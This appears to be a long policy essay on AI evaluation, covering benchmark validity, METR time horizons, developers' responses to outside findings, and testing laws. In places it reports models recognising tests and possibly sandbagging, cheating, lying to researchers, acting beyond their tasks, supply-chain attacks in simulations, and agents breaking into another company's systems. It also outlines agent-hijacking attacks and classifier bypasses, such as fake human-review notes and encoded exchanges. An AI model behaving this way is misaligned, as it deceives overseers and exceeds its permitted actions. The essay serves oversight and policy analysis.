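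Some of the flaws are easy to miss. AIME, a mathematics exam for strong school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how it handles large, awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a fixed format, so a model can lose points for formatting on a test meant to measure reasoning.

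The review covers only conference papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that developers build for their own system cards. A single expert judged most of the benchmarks. When two experts judged the same 46 papers, they agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but a few misjudged papers would not turn 16% into a majority.

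A later review of 210 safety benchmarks, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they have problems of their own. It found that 81% test only for known dangers with prompts written in advance, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. If one chatbot insults the user on 2 prompts in 100 and another explains how to make a poison on 2 in 100, most safety benchmarks would give them the same score.

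Pass rates also don't measure how often a danger arises in real use. A model that fails 5% of prompts about a rare crime may do less harm than one that fails 1% of prompts about self-harm, if users ask about self-harm a thousand times as often. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once the scores are combined with estimates of real-world use.

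Psychologists have dealt with similar problems since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their checks to AI. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A "safety" benchmark whose scores simply rise with general ability would fail the second check. Both checks require results for many models on many benchmarks, which developers' safety reporting lacks.

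### Models that recognise a test

If one model recognises tests more often than another, it can look safer even though the two are equally dangerous.

Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. The first never recognises a test, so it misbehaves in 10% of test runs. The second recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in only 5% of test runs and looks twice as safe.

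Evaluators have found signs that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities when high scores might lead its developer to remove those abilities or block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the runs in a control condition. The model may not hide its abilities, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the purpose of the test. Suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, so the 52% figure is a reason for caution, but readers can't use it to correct the score.

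METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But if one developer's model shows its reasoning and another's reveals less of it, as GPT-6 Astra does, evaluators will find more problems in the first model, and readers may wrongly conclude that it is worse.

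### Measuring the most capable models

METR has some of the most carefully designed tests of AI agents, but even METR is struggling to make them hard enough for the best models. By early 2026 its suite had about 230 tasks, and the best models could do most of them. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, the previous best model. The suite had too few long tasks to show how much better Opus 4.6 was.

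On November 20, 2026, METR published new results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the second half of the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months, but that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

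Estimates are common because tasks hard enough to challenge the best models are too expensive to produce in the numbers needed for precise measurement. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Even 50 tasks would be too few for fine comparisons. If two models took separate samples of 50 and scored around 60%, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could be due to chance.

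The open-ended tasks are even harder to grade. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models had still improved, since all of them were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

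Outside re-analysis of METR's data suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis also could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

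Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to check whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They mostly are, but difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

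Even a precise time horizon may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are extrapolations and the companies' employees choose which tasks to give to AI. Still, it shows that "a 12-hour time horizon" isn't evidence that the model can replace a day and a half of someone's work, even if METR measured its own tasks well.

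### Would one official benchmark help?

A government or standards body could reduce this confusion by choosing one benchmark and requiring every developer to report results on it, using the same tasks, number of attempts, scaffold and budget. Developers could then no longer pick the combination that suits their model or omit a bad result. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, adds that using similar tests across countries would cut the cost of operating across borders and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

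The most serious objection to an official safety benchmark is that developers would train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Google and OpenAI had the most Arena data to train on, as each had received about a fifth of the total. Every developer would have the same incentive to train for an official safety benchmark, because access to the market would depend on it. A model trained to refuse the benchmark's dangerous prompts might still answer other dangerous prompts.

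An official benchmark would also become outdated. METR's suite went from demanding to nearly saturated in about a year, despite a revision, and a standards body may need longer than that to agree on a standard. Some buyers might still treat a high score on an outdated test as proof that a model is safe.

A single benchmark with a faulty answer key or a poor definition of harm would also give the whole industry the same blind spot. Today's variety of tests makes scores hard to compare, but it also makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger the others missed. For this reason, the *roadmap* recommends balancing standardisation with customisation for different languages, cultures and uses.

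One official benchmark is therefore a poor remedy for most purposes. It makes more sense for a narrow, stable question whose answer a program can check, such as whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Even then, the individual test questions would have to change regularly.

### Reporting rules, hidden tests and outside reruns

Common reporting rules are the easiest alternative. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports and exactly which system they tested, including its tools and safeguards. It also asks them to report the budget, the number of attempts, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination and signs that the model recognised the test. STREAM has similar requirements for chemical and biological tests. Readers could then see, for example, that one score came from five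 attempts and another from one.

The guidance doesn't settle how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, where it matters most whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. It also allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. And although a reporting rule can help readers see that two scores aren't comparable, it doesn't make them comparable.

Governments have not yet filled these gaps. The *roadmap*, which gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, recommends building on two existing efforts. One is the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. The other is the "Zero Draft" project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which aims to get standards written faster. Standards bodies can revise such a draft, but it doesn't require developers to run or report any particular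 test.

Secret test sets held by a third party address contamination directly, but nobody else can check the questions. Many published benchmarks have poor definitions or unrepresentative tasks, and hidden ones probably have similar faults that fewer people will be able to find. The holder could reduce this problem by publishing sample questions and releasing each full set after retiring it. It would also have to keep developers from recording the questions during a test, for instance by using a sealed computing environment like the one Google DeepMind has tried.

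Reruns by outsiders are the best check on a developer's published score. Outsiders can also change one condition at a time to see how much the score depends on the setup. Reading the records of individual runs is just as important, as METR's correction for GPT-5.4 showed. But rerunning a flawed benchmark reproduces the flaw, and long agent tests are expensive to repeat.

These methods work best together. A testing body could standardise how many attempts a model gets, how much it may spend, which scaffolds it uses and how evaluators check for cheating. For each round, it could draw fresh tasks from a hidden pool instead of keeping a permanent list of questions. Every model would get one score under these common conditions, for comparison, and a second under the best setup that its developer or an outside expert could devise, to estimate how dangerous it might be. Outsiders would rerun a random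 sample of both kinds of test. When the difference between two models' scores is smaller than the margin of error, the body should report a tie.

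## Whether outside findings change what companies do

Outside testing makes people safer only if someone acts on the results. The case for it depends on evaluators finding and reporting dangers, and on developers then repairing the model, strengthening a safeguard or holding back the release. In November 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a count of how often developers have visibly responded in these ways.

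### The Belfer Center's count

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and then narrowed them down:

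| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results that point to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Those that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate and public company response | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a credible hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as things only its critics worry about. But those frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, so the count probably includes few findings about discrimination or privacy.

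Companies documented an adequate response to 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%). The researchers also found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The definition of a response is strict. The company must have made a specific change in proportion to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have documented the change publicly and credited the outside finding. A finding is therefore included in the 86% counted as having no response if the developer fixes the flaw but tells only the evaluator, or announces the fix without mentioning who found the problem.

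### What the missing responses could mean

The 86% therefore does not measure the share of findings that companies ignored. If developers had fixed half of the 154 without disclosing it, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 significant findings, or 57%, and the public record would be the same.

Developers may not disclose a fix, for the same security and legal reasons that limit their other disclosures. Some findings also lose their importance when a new model replaces the tested one, and nobody reports this. Developers had at most three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

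The count also relies on published reports. If an evaluator reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it, the flaw and the fix may never appear in the data, although developers may respond best to private reports. The count cannot measure deterrence either, because a developer that knows AISI will attack its safeguards next month has a reason to strengthen them now, which leaves AISI less to find.

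Other errors would make outside evaluation look more effective than it is. A company may credit an evaluator for a change it was going to make anyway. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a cybersecurity study, illustrates the problem. It examined 129 organisations from the outside and recorded 475 security findings. In March 2026 the researchers sent reports with repair advice covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the serious flaws were gone, but the rate was the same whether or not an organisation had received a report. Anyone who had followed only the 40 would probably have credited the reports with the repairs.

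One private email to a shipping company is a much weaker prompt to act than a published finding about a famous AI model, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But the Belfer count has the same problem with inference. It has no comparison group of similar flaws that outsiders found but never reported, so even the 25 documented responses don't measure how much the evaluations changed what companies did.

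Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny of AI companies, and deciding whether each response was proportionate required judgment. A more lenient group might have accepted more than 25. But it would have to reclassify 65 of the other 154 to bring the documented rate above half, and that would take a much looser definition, not just a more lenient reading of the same one.

Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers respond consistently and in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify, a narrower conclusion than the headline number might suggest. This would be true even if developers had secretly fixed every reported problem, and customers and regulators can't rely on repairs they can't see.

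### Flaws that developers fixed

Some outside findings clearly led to changes, and the best-documented ones concern security. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then the American government's testing centre, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

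OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new flaws that CAISI found in an OpenAI agent. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use them because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker gets the agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combination worked about half the time and would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

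The finding almost certainly caused this repair, because the flaws were new, the attack took an unusual mix of skills to build, and the fix came almost at once. But a study like the Belfer Center's would have had no company response to count if OpenAI had not published its account two months later.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. One group of flaws had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering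 moderation.

OpenAI reports that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of testing. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. AISI tested the repairs as well as the original safeguards, so this is better evidence of a fix than a developer's own claim.

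Anthropic also changed its safeguards after government tests. CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, both before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they found. Adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content got past the early classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic decided that the system's design was at fault and restructured it to address the whole class of attacks, rather than blocking only that encoding.

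Anthropic and OpenAI published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and AISI welcomed both on its website. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and neither listed any that it had decided not to act on. The accounts are good evidence that outside findings can change a safeguard, but they give almost no indication of how often this happens.

For each repaired flaw, the evaluator could also demonstrate the problem, and the developer could fix it without losing sales and confirm that it was gone. OpenAI has every reason to stop strangers from taking over its customers' accounts. It is much harder to know how to respond to AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, because no single patch removes a tendency, and the remedy may be to retrain the model or delay its successor. A developer's quick repair of a specific flaw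 is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a finding about a model's tendencies.

### Changes to a release

There is less evidence that outsiders have changed a release decision. The outside review that led OpenAI to change its testing of gpt-oss comes close. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations after reading a draft of OpenAI's method, a description of the training data and records of tests on an earlier model. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The outside reviewers improved the evidence for the release decision, but OpenAI had not asked them what to decide.

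Developers sometimes hold back a model because of their own findings. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the company cancelled the launch after internal testing. The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given.

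*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic would use the delay to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could go on longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a test that leaves Anthropic to decide when the model is ready.

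These cases show that developers sometimes give up a release for the sake of safety, but they don't support the premise that outside testing leads to such decisions. Timing may be part of the reason, since a developer's staff work with a model for months, while outsiders often start shortly before launch. The four days between AISI's advance test of GPT-6.2 Astra and the system card were long enough to patch a flaw like the ones in ChatGPT Agent, but not to retrain a model.

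### What companies did about their promises to the White House

Companies might be more likely to act on outside findings if they had publicly promised to do so. The 2023 White House commitments are a useful test because they covered outside red-teaming and rewards for people who report flaws, and researchers later checked what the companies had done.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, the 15 original signatories and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

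OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Two of the results bear directly on outside findings:

- On the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, the average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues were surprised by this, because a company that offers rewards for reports has every reason to advertise them.
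- Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They are also the two companies that published the repairs described above, so the best-documented responses come from companies that were already unusually open to government testers.

As in the Belfer study, companies lose points for what they don't disclose, even though most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. Secrecy is sometimes sensible. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but describing their defences in full would help thieves. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI's 83% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises,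 and Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off date, may have done more than its 13% suggests.

Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its behaviour, since it might have committed to things it was already doing. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, explaining what they did about each part.

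Companies can also weaken their voluntary commitments after the publicity fades. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a third-party review found in July that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Making an audit compulsory does not guarantee that a company will change its practices either. CDT says the likely problem with New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools was its narrow scope.

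An audit law with a narrow scope can fail to help applicants even when employers obey it. If the law covered only tools that make the final hiring decision, an employer could avoid the audit by having a manager approve each of the tool's recommendations. If the audit measured only one kind of bias, the employer could publish a clean result for a tool that was unfair in some other way.

A narrow audit law may never produce an alarming finding, while a frontier AI developer can receive one and ignore it. A law requiring tests of frontier models would need to avoid both problems. It could, for instance, cover models that developers use only internally as well as those they release, and require developers to act on the results.

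### Powers that AI evaluators lack

Casper and colleagues compare evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American regulators of drugs, aviation and banking already have three powers that AI evaluators generally lack:

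| Power | Drugs | Aviation | Banking | Outside AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel access | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories and demands trial data | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects manufacturers and airlines | Examiners read a bank's internal records | The developer decides what they see |
| Require a response | The FDA can refuse to approve a drug | The FAA can order repairs or ground an aircraft | Regulators can order a bank to correct its practices | They can recommend a change |
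| Verify the fix | The FDA can inspect again | The FAA checks a redesign before the aircraft flies again | Examiners return and check | The developer decides whether to invite them back |

An evaluator that cannot compel access may never produce a finding. Ruberry reported that Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model in September 2026, even though AISI is part of a government. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. In both cases the developer sets the terms, and outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

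Nobody was required to verify OpenAI's fixes after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. METR states that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so the public got an independent account of what went wrong but had only OpenAI's word that the remedies would prevent a repeat. AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards did independently check whether fixes worked, but only because OpenAI agreed to the testing.

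Regulators with all three powers still make mistakes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX and grounded it in March 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. It kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, until it had approved new flight-control software and other changes. The FAA's powers did not prevent the crashes, but afterward Boeing could not decide for itself whether the repair was good enough.

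A power to order repairs would be harder to use well in AI than in aviation. An aviation regulator can usually specify a safe part, but an AI evaluator may have good evidence that a model exceeds its authority in simulations and no reliable way to fix it. An order based on a flawed test could also make a model worse or keep a useful one off the market.

A duty to respond is a much lighter requirement. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, can't order anyone to change anything. But when it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal. If developers had a similar duty, a company could still reject an evaluator's finding, but it would have to explain why. It could give security details to a regulator in confidence. A study like the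 Belfer Center's could then separate the findings that developers fixed from those they disputed or ignored.

The main argument against stronger powers is that they might discourage the cooperation that produced the best results so far. In 2025 OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turned off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores in real time. Developers might be less forthcoming if every flaw could lead to a fine. This is a good reason not to penalize developers for flaws they help find and promptly repair. It is a weaker reason not to check the repairs, because an evaluator that has already built an attack can often run it again on the repaired system with little extra effort.

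## Laws and proposals for required testing and disclosure

No American law in force in December 2026 requires third-party testing of a frontier model before its release. California requires large developers to disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing a model, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Illinois will require a yearly third-party audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the company followed its own rules, not what its models can do. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for third-party testing, with exceptions, but signing it is voluntary.

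At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest developers accountable to licensed outside verifiers.

| | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | California in force; New York from January 1, 2027 | Mostly from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | In force for companies that sign | In force for companies that take part | A bill, not law |
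| Who tests or checks | The developer, and outsiders if it wants them | The developer tests; an outside auditor checks compliance | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | National security agencies | The developer, an outside auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier |
| When | By the time of release | Yearly | Mainly before release | Up to 30 days before early users get the model | Yearly audits; verifier's reports at least every six months |
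| Outsiders' access | None guaranteed | Necessary materials | "Appropriate" access | The model | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Standard | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework and the act's disclosure rules | The state of the art | A classified cyber benchmark | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The public and the state, with redactions | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The government | The government in full; the public with redactions |
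| After a bad result | Fines for breaking the framework or misleading the public | The same, with the auditor's report as evidence | The EU can fine the developer or restrict the model | No penalty | A written response, and an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

### California and New York

California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, quotes Newsom's objection that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

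In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the successor bill, SB 53, to require yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed this requirement from the final text, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators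 were involved".

A developer that used no outside evaluators can therefore comply by saying so. The law doesn't define "extent", so a sentence naming METR might be enough whether METR had the model for ten days or six months. The developer has to summarise the evaluators' findings only if their work was part of an assessment under its own framework.

SB 53 deals with the lack of agreed benchmarks by letting each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Leaving the choice of tests to developers keeps outdated tests out of the law, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. The state can easily show that a company broke a promise to hold back any model that scores above 60% on a named biology test, but it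 will hardly ever be able to show that a company broke a promise to weigh all the relevant evidence.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but the fines don't apply to them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because the attorney general mostly sees what a company chooses to write down, and would usually need an accident or a whistleblower to learn that the company had not followed it.

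SB 53 protects whistleblowers who manage the risk of serious incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who reported the same thing to an outside evaluator such as METR might have no protection under this law.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from such use, normally every three months. This rule would apply to Anthropic's unreleased Model 1 and Model 2 if their training passed the computing threshold.

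SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

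*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It also accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. SB 53 is a reasonable first step on this view, but most of the evidence it gathers will come from the developers themselves.

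The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required third-party evaluations, according to CSIS, but the final version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to further changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

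The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), mostly copies California's, including the wording on third-party evaluators. Some of its terms are stricter. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. But the bill has no whistleblower protections.

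New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These powers could matter more than the higher fines. The office might, for example, require the details on the STREAM checklist, such as how many attempts a model got, without a new act. The current act doesn't expressly let the office require outside tests.

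### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says it is the first state AI law to require audits. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid all three.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from January 1, 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test a model. CSIS describes the law more broadly, as requiring third-party evaluation.

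The Illinois approach gets around the lack of agreed benchmarks by having the auditor measure the company against its own promises. A developer's framework could commit it to an easy test of biological knowledge and allow it to release any model that scores below 90%. An auditor who confirms that the company ran the test and obeyed the threshold could then give it a clean report, even if the test is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

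The audit still helps enforce some voluntary promises. If a company's framework promises outside testing before every release, the auditor can check whether the testing took place. If it didn't, the state can fine the company up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that makes no such promise doesn't violate its framework by skipping outside testing.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest". If it means only owning shares, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite being a large user of its programming tool, but it could not if the term includes major commercial contracts. The attorney general or a court may have to decide what the term means.

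The act entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor who sees only documents can learn what the developer's policy is, but will have more trouble checking whether the developer follows it.

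The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and must describe and justify any redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the act gives them no clear right to demand the full one. State officials may therefore not see enough to judge whether a redaction was necessary. This is a serious weakness because, as METR's experience at Anthropic showed, the redacted evidence can be the most informative.

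### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. As CSIS points out, developers can do the evaluation internally.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet these duties, is stricter. A company that signs it must use outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or unless it can't find adequate experts. Industry argued during the drafting that outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

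Both exceptions could end up covering many models. GPT-6.2 Astra was released eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and its developer might have argued that the two were similar, even though the newer model broke into AISI's hardest test network in about a third of the time. If every developer wants the same few evaluators in the same month, some will truthfully report that they couldn't find any.

The Code refers to "appropriate" access and the state of the art rather than naming a compulsory benchmark, so the required tests can change as the science improves. However, a developer and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is, and there is no accepted test to settle the disagreement.

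EU rules also reach more models. Their main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. As of May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI put only three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their computing figures secret. The AI Office can also add a smaller model that it considers dangerous, which answers the objection in Newsom's veto, while SB 53 leaves that objection unanswered. The Code also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, whereas the American laws concentrate on mass casualties and damage of more than $1 billion.

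The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models only since August 2026. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These powers give developers a reason to cooperate with outside evaluators, which none of the state laws do.

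### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration mostly opposed new AI rules until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of the model's ability to find software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June made the process voluntary.

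The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a process in which national security agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the benchmark's threshold. Participating developers are then expected to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. After that, the models go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

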